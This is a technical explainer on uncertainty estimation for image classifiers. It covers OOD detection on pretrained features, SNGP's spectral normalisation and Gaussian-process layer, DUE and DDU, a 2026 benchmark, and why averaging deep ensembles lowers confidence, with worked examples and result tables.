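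$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{-\mathrm{Tr}\,(\nabla_z s(z))}$$

where the denominator measures how sharply the distribution curves around $z$. If the features followed a standard bell curve in $d$ dimensions, $s(z)$ would be $-z$ and the denominator would be $d$. A typical vector has a squared length of about $d$, so $T$ would be about 1. A vector twice as long would give 4. Real features are less regular, so ReSCOPED learns which values of $T$ are usual for known images and flags the unusual ones.

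The hardest image tests used 200 ImageNet classes as the known ones and SSB-hard and NINCO as the unknown ones. The AUROCs, averaged over the two unknown sets, were:

| DINOv3 version | Mahalanobis, no labels | ReSCOPED | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.707 | 0.614 | 0.093 |
| Base | 0.797 | 0.834 | 0.037 |
| Large | 0.887 | 0.882 | 0.005 |

Both detectors improved greatly with model size, and the difference between them nearly disappeared. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as pretrained features improve. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unknown ones, they report an AUROC of 94.3% for ReSCOPED on the unaltered features of the large DINOv3, close to that of the fine-tuned transformers of Fort and colleagues. Labels and fine-tuning thus seem less necessary for detecting unknown classes that resemble the known ones than they did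 in 2021.

The gain from size is large on these tests but not universal. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and street-view house numbers as the unknown, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector fell slightly with each step up in size, from 0.997 to 0.990 to 0.983. Newer networks were not always better either. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the base version of DINOv2 reached 0.952, but the base version of DINOv3 reached only 0.923. SSB-hard also comes from ImageNet-21K, so DINOv3's pretraining data may well have included similar pictures.

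There is less evidence that the gap between detectors narrows with model size than that larger models detect unfamiliar classes better. For images, the narrowing appears mainly in the three networks in the table. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, both detectors already scored 0.864 with the small version, so there was no gap to narrow. Barkley and colleagues tested only two detectors, both based on features, and acknowledge that others may behave differently.

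The results of Li and colleagues suggest that scores based on logits benefit more from a larger network than maximum softmax probability (MSP) does. For ResNet-50, switching from MSP to the maximum logit raised the share of ImageNet-OOD images accepted as familiar from 77% to 80%. For the larger DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the same switch lowered it from 56% to 45%. Because the choice of score mattered more for the larger network, a user who moves to a larger network should compare scores again on unknown images like those expected in use.

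## Spectral normalisation and distance-aware uncertainty

The detectors compared so far take a trained network's features as they are, even where those features mix dogs with cats. Another approach changes the network so that unfamiliar images stay apart from familiar ones and the output becomes less certain as an image moves away from the training data. The best-known method of this kind is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced it, and *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to ImageNet. SNGP needs one network and one pass per image, and it made the ResNets in these papers much better calibrated. Spectral normalisation contributed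 little to that improvement, most of which came from a new output layer.

### Why a softmax classifier can be confident about strange images

The last layer of an ordinary classifier computes each logit as a dot product between the image's feature vector $h(x)$ and a weight vector $\beta_k$ for the class:

$$z_k = h(x)^\top \beta_k$$

Suppose a familiar image has logits of 2, 1 and 0, and a strange image has a feature vector that points in the same direction but is five times as long. The strange image's logits are 10, 5 and 0, so the confidence rises from 0.67 to 0.99. Softmax confidence depends on the distance to the decision boundary, where two classes tie for first place, and the strange image is farther from that boundary as well as from the training data.

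The other problem is feature collapse, in which a network gives clearly different images nearly the same features, so no output layer can tell them apart. This happened to the dog and cat images in Li and colleagues' ResNet-18.

Liu and colleagues illustrate both problems with points on a plane. They trained 12-layer residual networks on two moon-shaped classes of 500 points each and kept a third cluster out of training. An ensemble of ten ordinary networks was uncertain only near the boundary between the moons, and so was confident about the third cluster. Replacing the output layer alone did not cure this, because the features could still collapse. When the researchers also constrained the hidden layers, uncertainty rose away from the moons in every direction, much as it does in a Gaussian process fitted directly to the points. (A Gaussian process predicts from similarity to the training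 examples and becomes uncertain where no example is similar.)

### Distance awareness

Liu and colleagues call a classifier distance aware if some measure $u$ of its uncertainty depends on the distance to the training data through a monotonic function $v$:

$$u(x) = v\big(d(x, \text{training data})\big)$$

Their argument for this property starts from the worst case. Training reveals nothing about the correct probabilities outside the region that the training data cover, so they ask which prediction would score best if nature chose the most damaging answer there. For the Brier score and the log score, the best prediction is a mixture:

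$$p(y \mid x) = P(\text{familiar})\;p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) + \big(1 - P(\text{familiar})\big)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes. If a network with 1,000 classes gives "tabby cat" a probability of 0.95, but the image has only a 60% chance of being familiar, the mixture gives 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.001, or about 0.57. To compute this, a classifier must estimate how likely the image is to be familiar, and Liu and colleagues reason that it must therefore measure how far the image is from the training data.

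The mixture is deliberately cautious, even though unknown classes often resemble known ones and "truck" is a better guess for a pickup truck than an even spread over all classes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and regard distance to the decision boundary as an equally legitimate measure of uncertainty. It suits users who expect only familiar classes and want to find ambiguous images, while distance to the training data is more suitable for those who must guard against unfamiliar inputs.

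The definition itself is flawed because it uses the average distance to all training examples. For example, three equally large clusters could lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from its empty centre. The centre would then have an average distance of 1 to the data, while a training example at a corner would have an average distance of 1.15. A classifier that followed the definition would be less certain about its own training examples than about the empty centre. A Gaussian process avoids this because its uncertainty falls near individual examples.

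A deep network can be distance aware if it meets two conditions. The output layer must respond to distances between feature vectors, and those distances must reflect distances between the inputs. The second condition is called bi-Lipschitz and has two sides:

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2\, d(x, x'), \qquad 0 < L_1 < L_2$$

With $L_1 = 0.5$ and $L_2 = 2$, two images at a distance of 10 must have features between 5 and 20 apart. The lower limit rules out feature collapse, and the upper limit stops tiny changes to an image from moving its features far.

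The meaning of the condition depends on the distance $d$. A photograph shifted slightly may differ from the original at almost every pixel and still show the same cat, while the viceroy butterfly differs from the monarch by one black line. A good classifier has to shrink the first difference and enlarge the second, so it cannot simply preserve pixel distances. Liu and colleagues want to preserve a "semantic" distance instead, but the constraint in SNGP acts on the numbers that enter each layer. They call the relation between the two distances complex and offer their discussion as a starting point.

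### How SNGP works

SNGP constrains the network's hidden layers and replaces its output layer. For each image, the new layer gives class scores and their variance, which SNGP uses to adjust the probabilities and so set the final confidence.

1. **Estimate how far each layer can stretch its input.** The largest factor by which a weight matrix $W$ can lengthen a vector is its largest singular value, or spectral norm. Power iteration estimates it by multiplying a vector by $W$ and then by the transpose of $W$, and rescaling the result to length 1. Each round turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. If a matrix stretches by 3 in one direction and by 1 in another, a vector halfway between them is stretched by 2.24 at first and by 2.98 after one round.

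2. **Rescale the weights that exceed a bound.** If the estimate $\hat\lambda$ is larger than a chosen bound $c$, training replaces $W$ with $cW/\hat\lambda$. With $c = 6$, a layer with a norm of 8 has all its weights multiplied by 0.75, and a layer with a norm of 3 stays as it is. Training repeats both steps at every update.

3. **Turn the features into random waves.** The new output layer multiplies the features by a fixed random matrix $W_r$, adds a fixed random offset $b_r$ and takes cosines:

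$$\phi(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{D}}\,\cos\big(W_r h(x) + b_r\big)$$

4. **Compute the logits.** Each class has trainable weights $\beta_k$, and its logit is $\phi(x)^\top\beta_k$. A cosine never exceeds 1, so the logits can no longer grow without limit as the features get longer.

5. **Compute the variance.** During the last pass through the training images, the method records which directions of $\phi$ they occupy. With two classes and predicted probabilities $p_i$, the record and the resulting variance are

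$$\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top, \qquad \mathrm{var}(x) = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)$$

6. **Temper the logits.** The method divides all logits by a number that grows with the variance, and then applies the softmax:

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\mathrm{var}(x)}}\right)$$

The random waves in step 3 make a Gaussian process affordable. An exact one would have to invert a matrix with a row and a column for every training image, which for ImageNet means more than 1.6 trillion entries. The dot product of two wave vectors approximates the similarity that the exact method would use:

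$$\phi(x)^\top\phi(x') \approx \sigma^2 e^{-\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert^2/2}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the similarity is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. Liu and colleagues used $D = 1{,}024$ waves, so the matrix to invert is only $1{,}024 \times 1{,}024$. The approximation introduces some distortion. In a one-dimensional test, it followed the exact Gaussian process closely but added small periodic fluctuations, because cosines repeat.

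In step 5, the constant $\tau$ sets the variance where there are no training images. If $\tau$ is 1 and the training images add 99 in some direction, the variance in that direction is 0.01, compared with 1 in a direction with no training images. In step 6, higher variance lowers the confidence. An image with logits of 2, 1 and 0 has a confidence of 0.67 if the variance is close to zero, and 0.49 if the variance is 10.

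The divisor works like a temperature that depends on how unfamiliar the image is. The constant $\sigma$ scales all the variances together, so it acts much like a shared temperature. Liu and colleagues fit it as in temperature scaling, by minimising the NLL on held-out images.

The similarity formula also depends on the scale of the features, which matters more when a network has many features. If two images differ by 0.2 in each of 2,048 features, their squared distance is 82 and their similarity is practically zero, so every image would look isolated. Using a smaller standard deviation for the entries of the random matrix corrects this. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used 1.0 on CIFAR-10 but 0.05 on ImageNet in *probly*, a software package with a benchmark of uncertainty methods. The smaller value raises the similarity in the example to 0.90.

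### What the bound guarantees in a deep network

Spectral normalisation is meant to secure the two-sided condition through the structure of residual networks. A residual block adds a correction to its input, $h_l(x) = x + g_l(x)$, and the part that computes the correction $g_l$ is its residual branch. Suppose that the correction changes by at most $\alpha$ times as much as the input does, which makes $\alpha$ the branch's Lipschitz constant. If two inputs are a distance $d$ apart, their corrections differ by at most $\alpha d$, so the outputs are at least $(1-\alpha)d$ and at most $(1+\alpha)d$ apart. Each further block multiplies the limits again. After $L$ blocks with $\alpha$ below 1,

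$$(1-\alpha)^L\, d(x,x') \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^L\, d(x,x')$$

The limits spread apart quickly with depth:

| Residual blocks | Lower factor at α = 0.5 | Upper factor at α = 0.5 | α needed for a lower factor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 58 | 0.067 |
| 16 (as in ResNet-50) | 0.000015 | 657 | 0.042 |
| 33 (as in ResNet-101) | 0.0000000001 | about 650,000 | 0.021 |

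With ten blocks, the guarantee allows the features of two very different images to be a thousand times closer together than the images themselves, so it does little to rule out collapse. The formula has depth in the exponent and does not include width. A deeper member of a model family therefore has a weaker guarantee at the same $\alpha$, and keeping the guarantee would require smaller corrections in each block as depth increases. Liu and colleagues warn that overly tight bounds push the network towards copying its input, which reduces accuracy.

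The derivation also assumes that the input and features have the same number of dimensions. A ResNet-50 turns a 224 by 224 colour image (150,528 numbers) into 2,048 features, so it must lose information. For these reasons, Liu and colleagues say that preserving distance strictly is impossible and probably undesirable in practice. They aim to preserve it approximately and choose $c$ based on results on validation data.

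The bound used in practice can be far above 1. Hofman and colleagues set it to 6.0, with one power iteration per update. A branch with a single layer may then have $\alpha = 6$, which makes $1-\alpha$ negative, so the lower limit no longer rules out collapse. For example, a branch that computes $g(x) = -x$ has a Lipschitz constant of only 1, yet its block outputs zero for every input. For ten blocks with $\alpha = 6$, the upper limit allows distances to grow by a factor of $7^{10}$, or more than 280 million. At this setting, spectral normalisation restrains the weights mildly, and only experiments can show whether it helps.

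### Results and the contribution of each part

The main experiments of Liu and colleagues on small images used Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with ten times the usual width. They trained each version ten times, including versions with only one of SNGP's two parts. These are the averages on CIFAR-100, with AUROCs for MSP in the last two columns:

| | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, corrupted images | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
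|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80.4% | 0.107 | 0.258 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 80.5% | 0.111 | 0.268 | 0.798 | 0.793 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 80.3% | 0.034 | 0.059 | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| SNGP | 80.3% | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten ordinary networks | 82.5% | 0.041 | 0.146 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| Ensemble of ten SNGPs | 82.5% | 0.028 | 0.064 | 0.838 | 0.819 |

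On CIFAR-100, SNGP greatly reduced calibration error without losing accuracy, and on corrupted images it was better calibrated than an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. The ensemble was more accurate and better at detecting CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution, though they resemble those in CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, SNGP reduced ECE from 0.028 to 0.017, while the ensemble reduced it to 0.011.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the Gaussian-process layer. Spectral normalisation alone slightly worsened ECE on CIFAR-100. Adding it to the Gaussian-process layer raised the AUROC for house numbers by 0.011, but results varied by about 0.02 between training runs. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, adding it lowered that AUROC from 0.964 to 0.960.

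On ImageNet, with ResNet-50, the pattern was similar:

| | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, corrupted images | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.2% | 0.032 | 0.103 | 0.939 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 76.4% | 0.079 | 0.074 | 0.96 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 76.0% | 0.017 | 0.049 | 0.93 |
| SNGP | 76.1% | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.93 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 77.9% | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.857 |
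| Ensemble of SNGPs | 78.1% | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.851 |

A single SNGP matched the ensemble's ECE but not its accuracy or NLL. Spectral normalisation alone more than doubled ECE on ordinary images but lowered it on corrupted ones. Underconfident networks show this pattern under shift, so the constraint may have lowered confidence on both kinds of image. Combining SNGPs into an ensemble improved accuracy and NLL but tripled their ECE on ordinary images.

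The calibration comparison is not quite even, because SNGP has the fitted constant $\sigma$, while the tables include no temperature-scaled version of the ordinary network. Temperature scaling might have closed much of the gap on clean images, but probably less of it on corrupted images, where a temperature fitted to clean images often doesn't correct calibration enough.

Data augmentation improved calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images more than SNGP did. Training with AugMix's distorted images cut the ordinary network's ECE from 0.153 to 0.035, compared with 0.099 for SNGP, and combining the two methods reduced it to 0.026. On CIFAR-100, SNGP did better, at 0.060 against 0.131 for AugMix. Liu and colleagues see augmentation as another way to teach a network which differences matter. It works near the training images, where the corrupted test images lie, whereas spectral normalisation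 applies to all inputs.

Using MSP may also underestimate how well SNGP can detect out-of-distribution images. With the Dempster–Shafer score, $K/(K+\sum_k e^{z_k})$, the AUROC for house numbers against CIFAR-10 rose from 0.960 to 0.984. This score falls whenever $\sum_k e^{z_k}$ rises, so it ranks images exactly as the energy score does.

Spectral normalisation contributed more outside image classification. Liu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested it on 60 classes discovered later. The AUROC was 0.640 for the ordinary network, 0.658 with spectral normalisation, 0.654 with the Gaussian-process layer and 0.672 with both. Liu and colleagues suggest that the method may help more where good augmentations are hard to design, but one small network is weak evidence for that.

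### DUE and DDU

Two later methods keep SNGP's constrained hidden layers and change the rest. In a 2021 paper on feature collapse, van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed DUE, which replaces SNGP's random waves with a variational Gaussian process. This process summarises the training data through a limited number of learned reference points in feature space, called inducing points. An image's uncertainty depends on its similarity to these points.

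The choice of approximation affects predictions far from the data. In a one-dimensional test by Liu and colleagues, a variational Gaussian process did not return to a neutral prediction between and beyond the training points, and its output there depended on where the inducing points were. They add that a more modern version might not have this problem, and that DUE gave promising results on toy data.

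DDU, short for deep deterministic uncertainty, leaves even the softmax layer in place. Mukhoti and colleagues train an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fit a Gaussian distribution to the feature vectors of each class. For a new image, the method reports two numbers:

- The entropy of the softmax output, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, serves as the aleatoric uncertainty.
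- The negative log-density of the features under the fitted Gaussians serves as the epistemic uncertainty.

A photograph of an animal halfway between two known breeds should have high predictive entropy and ordinary feature density, while an unknown object should have low feature density regardless of its entropy. Apart from the use of spectral normalisation in training, this method is close to the Mahalanobis detector, and it also fails when the network maps unknown objects to the same features as known ones.

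In 2022, Liu and colleagues wrote that such methods were still too computationally demanding for tasks with as many classes as ImageNet. Full covariance matrices over 2,048 features for 1,000 classes contain more than four billion entries in total, and each matrix has to be estimated from about 1,300 images. Researchers have since run DDU at that scale, however.

### The 2026 benchmark

Hofman and colleagues compared 23 methods under one protocol, with three runs each. On CIFAR-10 they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. On ImageNet they started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and fine-tuned it for 20 epochs. Selective prediction is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of rejected images, and the other columns are AUROCs for unknown classes:

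| | CIFAR-10: selective | near-OOD | far-OOD | ImageNet: selective | near-OOD | far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| SNGP | 0.991 | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

In every column, SNGP was worse than the plain network and the ensemble was better. The 0.035 gap in selective prediction on ImageNet is far larger than the variation between runs. SNGP also did badly when its uncertainty was used to choose which CIFAR-10 images to label next. The resulting networks averaged 0.739 accuracy, compared with 0.794 for an ordinary network with randomly chosen images.

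These results weaken the case for SNGP as a ready-made improvement, but several differences from the earlier experiments could explain them. Hofman and colleagues took hyperparameters from the original papers, while Liu and colleagues recommend tuning the bound on validation data. Hofman and colleagues also scored unknown images by the disagreement among 100 samples from the output layer, whereas Liu and colleagues used the final confidence. On ImageNet, SNGP had to learn a new output layer during a short fine-tuning run. Its worse selective prediction may therefore partly reflect lower accuracy, because the area under the curve depends on both accuracy and how well the uncertainty scores rank predictions. These explanations do not help a user who wants a method that works without much tuning.

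On CIFAR-10, DDU came close to the ensemble on near-OOD images and beat it on far-OOD images. On ImageNet it still improved far-OOD detection, but scored almost 0.10 below the plain network on near-OOD images. The Mahalanobis distance had the same weakness on an ordinary ResNet-50 in tests by Zhang and colleagues, and training with spectral normalisation evidently did not remove it. We can learn little about DDU's density estimate from its selective prediction result, because the benchmark used softmax entropy for that task.

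### Calibration under distribution shift

Postels and colleagues criticised single-network methods of this kind more generally in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022). They found that these methods detect unknown images well but give poorly calibrated uncertainty under distribution shift, and concluded that this poor calibration undermines their practical use.

This weakness may arise because distance measures how unusual an image is, while calibration requires knowing how often the network is wrong about such images. A change of lighting might move an image's features far from the training data without causing many mistakes. Blur might remove the details that distinguish two breeds of dog while leaving the features close to the training data. A single mapping from distance to confidence therefore cannot be accurate for both kinds of change.

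The corruption results of Liu and colleagues suggest the opposite, at least for SNGP. Its ECE of 0.045 on corrupted ImageNet images was less than half the ordinary network's and about equal to the ensemble's. Both findings can be true, because SNGP's final probabilities can be well calibrated even if its variance alone is a poor guide to errors. The probabilities combine the variance, which reflects the distance to the data, with the logits, which reflect the distance to the boundary. A single ECE for all corrupted images can also hide overconfidence under one kind of corruption and underconfidence under another. The criticism applies more to using the distance-based number by itself, as DDU does for epistemic uncertainty, than to using SNGP's probabilities.

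### Vision transformers and large pretrained models

Vision transformers also consist of residual blocks, but spectral normalisation does not carry over to them directly because of attention, the operation by which each patch of the image gathers information from the others. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, which means that no fixed number limits how much its output can change relative to a change in its input.

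A small example shows why bounding the weights is not enough. Take three patches, each described by one number: 0, $s$ and $-s$. Let all attention weights be 1, so that every weight matrix has a spectral norm of 1. The output for the first patch is an average of the three numbers, weighted in proportion to $e^{x_1 x_j}$, where $x_1$ is the first patch's own number and $x_j$ is the number of the patch it attends to. At $x_1 = 0$ the weights are equal and the output is 0. If $x_1$ rises by a tiny amount $\delta$, the output changes by

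$$\frac{1+2s^2}{3}\,\delta$$

For $s = 1$ the change is $\delta$, and for $s = 10$ it is $67\delta$. The weights are the same, but the response depends on how far apart the patches are. Real transformers rescale their vectors before attention, which keeps the response finite, but we cannot tell from the spectral norm of the weights how large it can be. The lower limit for residual blocks needs a constant below 1, so it does not follow.

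Kim and colleagues also proposed attention based on distances instead of dot products, and this version has a Lipschitz constant. A pretrained model cannot simply adopt it, because the model's weights were learned for standard attention. SNGP's output layer can run on top of any network, whether or not that network has a Lipschitz constant.

The best evidence that SNGP can work with a transformer comes from text. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, a pretrained language model, to sort requests to a chatbot into 150 categories and to detect requests that belong to none:

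| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, unknown requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.5% | 0.024 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 95.4% | 0.037 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 95.9% | 0.075 | 0.941 |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 0.014 | 0.969 |
| Ensemble of ten ordinary networks | 97.5% | 0.013 | 0.964 |

Here, each part alone worsened calibration, but together they improved it and detected unknown requests slightly better than the ensemble did. The combination therefore helped in practice, even though there is no formal guarantee for attention. However, BERT-base is small by current standards, and the result is for sentences rather than images.

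The case for spectral normalisation is weaker for large pretrained image models. The pretrained ResNet-50 in the 2026 benchmark got worse with SNGP, and pretraining makes the bound hard to choose. A tight bound rescales weights that already work and can undo part of the benefit of pretraining, while a loose bound leaves most of them unchanged. Large models may also need the constraint less, since a simple distance on DINOv3's unaltered features detected unknown ImageNet classes better with each increase in model size.

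None of these experiments compares the same large vision transformer with and without spectral normalisation, so a benefit remains possible. Such a comparison would also need to include the Gaussian-process layer alone, because that layer produced most of SNGP's gains on images. Until then, anyone with a large pretrained model has good reason to try a distance score on its existing features first, because this requires no retraining.

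## How averaging an ensemble changes calibration

In Liu and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, averaging several ordinary networks roughly halved the ECE, but averaging several SNGPs tripled it. Both results can be explained by averaging making predictions less confident and usually more accurate. This corrects overconfident networks but makes already calibrated ones underconfident.

### How a deep ensemble works

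A deep ensemble consists of several networks, called members, with the same architecture and the same training data. Each member starts from its own random weights, and training usually shows it the images in its own random order. The members therefore end up with different weights and make partly different mistakes. To classify an image, the ensemble averages the members' probabilities for each class:

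$$p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of members, and $p_k^{(m)}$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$. The class with the highest average probability is the prediction, and that average is the confidence. Researchers have combined neural networks since at least 1990, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed in 2017 that deep ensembles also give good uncertainty estimates.

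### Why averaging lowers confidence

Suppose that two members disagree about a photograph:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Member 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.375 | 0.075 |

The members have confidences of 0.80 and 0.60, which average 0.70, but the ensemble's confidence is only 0.55. This is because member 2's top class is "dog", and it assigns the winning class a probability of 0.30.

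The same happens with any number of members and classes. Whichever class the ensemble chooses, no member can give it more than that member's own highest probability. The maximum of the average is therefore at most the average of the maxima:

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k p_k^{(m)}$$

The two sides are equal only if the ensemble's class is the top class of every member. The inequality holds for each image, so it also holds for the mean over a test set. Averaging therefore never raises mean confidence, and lowers it whenever members disagree about the class of some images.

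Accuracy comes with no such guarantee, but it usually rises because the other members can outvote one member's mistake. Let $a$ and $c$ be the accuracy and mean confidence of the ensemble, and $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ the same quantities averaged over the members. Then

$$a - c = (\bar a - \bar c) + (a - \bar a) + (\bar c - c)$$

The ensemble's underconfidence is that of its members, plus the gain in accuracy, plus the loss of confidence.

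Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, prove that if mean confidence equals accuracy for every member and for the ensemble, the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its members are on average. Under those conditions, the ensemble's accuracy equals its mean confidence, which by the inequality is at most the members' average confidence, and that equals their average accuracy. So if averaging calibrated members improves accuracy, the ensemble must be underconfident. The proof also covers members that are calibrated at every level of confidence, because their mean confidence equals their accuracy.

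The problem arises only for the top class. Wu and Gales also show that if each member's average probability for every class matches the share of images in that class, the ensemble's does too. Averaging therefore does not favour some classes over others.

How much confidence the ensemble loses depends on how far its members disagree. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, give an exact formula for two classes. For each classifier they take the actual squared error of its probabilities and subtract the squared error that would result if those probabilities were correct. The difference $D$ is zero for a calibrated classifier, and among classifiers with the same squared error, a less confident one has a lower $D$. For an ensemble with equal weights,

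$$D_{\text{ensemble}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m D_m - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{E}\left[\left(p^{(i)}-p^{(j)}\right)^2\right]$$

Averaging two members lowers $D$ by 0.02 if they always differ by 0.2, and by 0.18 if they always differ by 0.6. An ensemble of calibrated members has a negative $D$ unless the members are identical.

### Overconfident, calibrated and underconfident members

Whether averaging helps calibration therefore depends on the members. These three cases are illustrations, not measurements. Each pair gives mean confidence, then accuracy:

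| Members | Average member | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 85%, 80% | 82%, 82% |
| Calibrated | 80%, 80% | 77%, 82% |
| Underconfident | 77%, 86% | 75%, 87% |

In the first case, averaging removes the overconfidence, though in practice it could remove too little or too much. In the second, it creates a gap of five percentage points, and in the third, it widens the gap from nine points to twelve. ECE is never smaller than the overall gap, so it would be at least 0.05 in the second case and 0.12 in the third.

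The recent underconfident ImageNet networks resemble the third case. ConvNeXt, for example, appeared underconfident by about nine points. If averaging several ConvNeXts raised accuracy by one point, the gap would grow to at least ten points, because averaging cannot raise mean confidence. An ensemble of such networks should therefore be more accurate than a single one but worse calibrated, unless its users correct the probabilities.

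Rahaman and Thiery ran a similar test on smaller networks, training ResNet-18s on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup, which tends to make networks underconfident. ECE was 0.073 for one network, 0.124 for an ensemble of four and 0.139 for an ensemble of fifteen. The Brier score improved from 0.464 for one network to 0.432 for fifteen, so averaging gave better probabilities overall despite the worse calibration. Other forms of averaging also raised ECE. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with different random parts switched off and averages the outputs, raised it from 0.049 to 0.091 for networks trained with mixup on all of CIFAR-100.

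They also tested the other two cases, using ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-100 without mixup:

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.78 |
| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.86 |
| Ensemble with its average temperature-scaled | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.77 |

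The unscaled networks were overconfident, and averaging improved their calibration. Temperature scaling made the single networks almost calibrated, but their ensemble had more than six times their ECE. If that ensemble was underconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was about 65%, compared with roughly 71% for its members. This drop would explain part of the gap between the ensemble's confidence and its accuracy, and the rise in accuracy would explain the rest.

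Averaging probably lowered confidence too much even for the unscaled networks. Their mean confidence was at most 80.6% (accuracy plus ECE), and averaging could not raise it. The ensemble was therefore overconfident by at most 2.2 points on average. That is too little to explain its ECE of 0.059, so it must have been underconfident on many images. In all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best temperature for the averaged prediction was below 1, which also suggests underconfidence.

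### Ensembles and data augmentation

Augmentation and ensembling both tend to improve accuracy, so it is natural to combine them. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, found that the combination can make calibration worse than ensembling alone. They trained ensembles of four Wide ResNet-28-10s:

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10: accuracy | ECE | ECE, corrupted | CIFAR-100: accuracy | ECE | ECE, corrupted |
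|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.7% | 0.008 | 0.098 | 82.7% | 0.021 | 0.138 |
| Mixup | 97.1% | 0.062 | 0.080 | 83.9% | 0.094 | 0.089 |
| AugMix | 97.4% | 0.006 | 0.033 | 84.2% | 0.051 | 0.067 |
| CAMixup | 97.0% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 83.7% | 0.052 | 0.086 |

Mixup raised accuracy on both data sets, but ECE on ordinary images rose almost eightfold on CIFAR-10 and more than fourfold on CIFAR-100. Mixup's blended labels lower each member's confidence, and averaging lowers it further. Label smoothing had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 ensembles, especially when it moved 20% or more of the probability away from the correct class.

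AugMix distorts images without changing their labels, so Wen and colleagues expected it to combine well with ensembling. It did on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it raised the ensemble's ECE from 0.021 to 0.051, so blended labels cannot be the only cause. AugMix may have already made the members less overconfident, leaving less for averaging to correct.

Wen and colleagues designed CAMixup to reduce the miscalibration that mixup adds to ensembles. After each pass through the training data, it compares confidence with accuracy for every class on held-out images, then applies mixup only to classes on which the model is overconfident. This kept most of mixup's gain in accuracy and removed much of the added miscalibration, but the ensembles were still worse calibrated on ordinary images than ensembles trained with standard augmentation.

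On ImageNet, mixup did very little harm to calibration. The experiment used a ResNet-50 with BatchEnsemble, a less resource-intensive ensemble method whose four members share most of their weights. Mixup raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5% and ECE from 0.020 to 0.021, while CAMixup gave 77.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.015. The large effects seen on CIFAR may therefore be smaller on ImageNet.

Augmentation can also help an ensemble's calibration. In *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, Stickland and Murray (2020) gave each member a different augmentation, which improved both accuracy and calibration on familiar and shifted images. They also mixed unaugmented images into the training data to avoid miscalibration on familiar images.

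### Why ensembles often do well under distribution shift

Mixup worsened the calibration of Wen and colleagues' ensembles on ordinary images but improved it on corrupted ones. Mixup lowers confidence, and networks usually have more overconfidence to correct under distribution shift.

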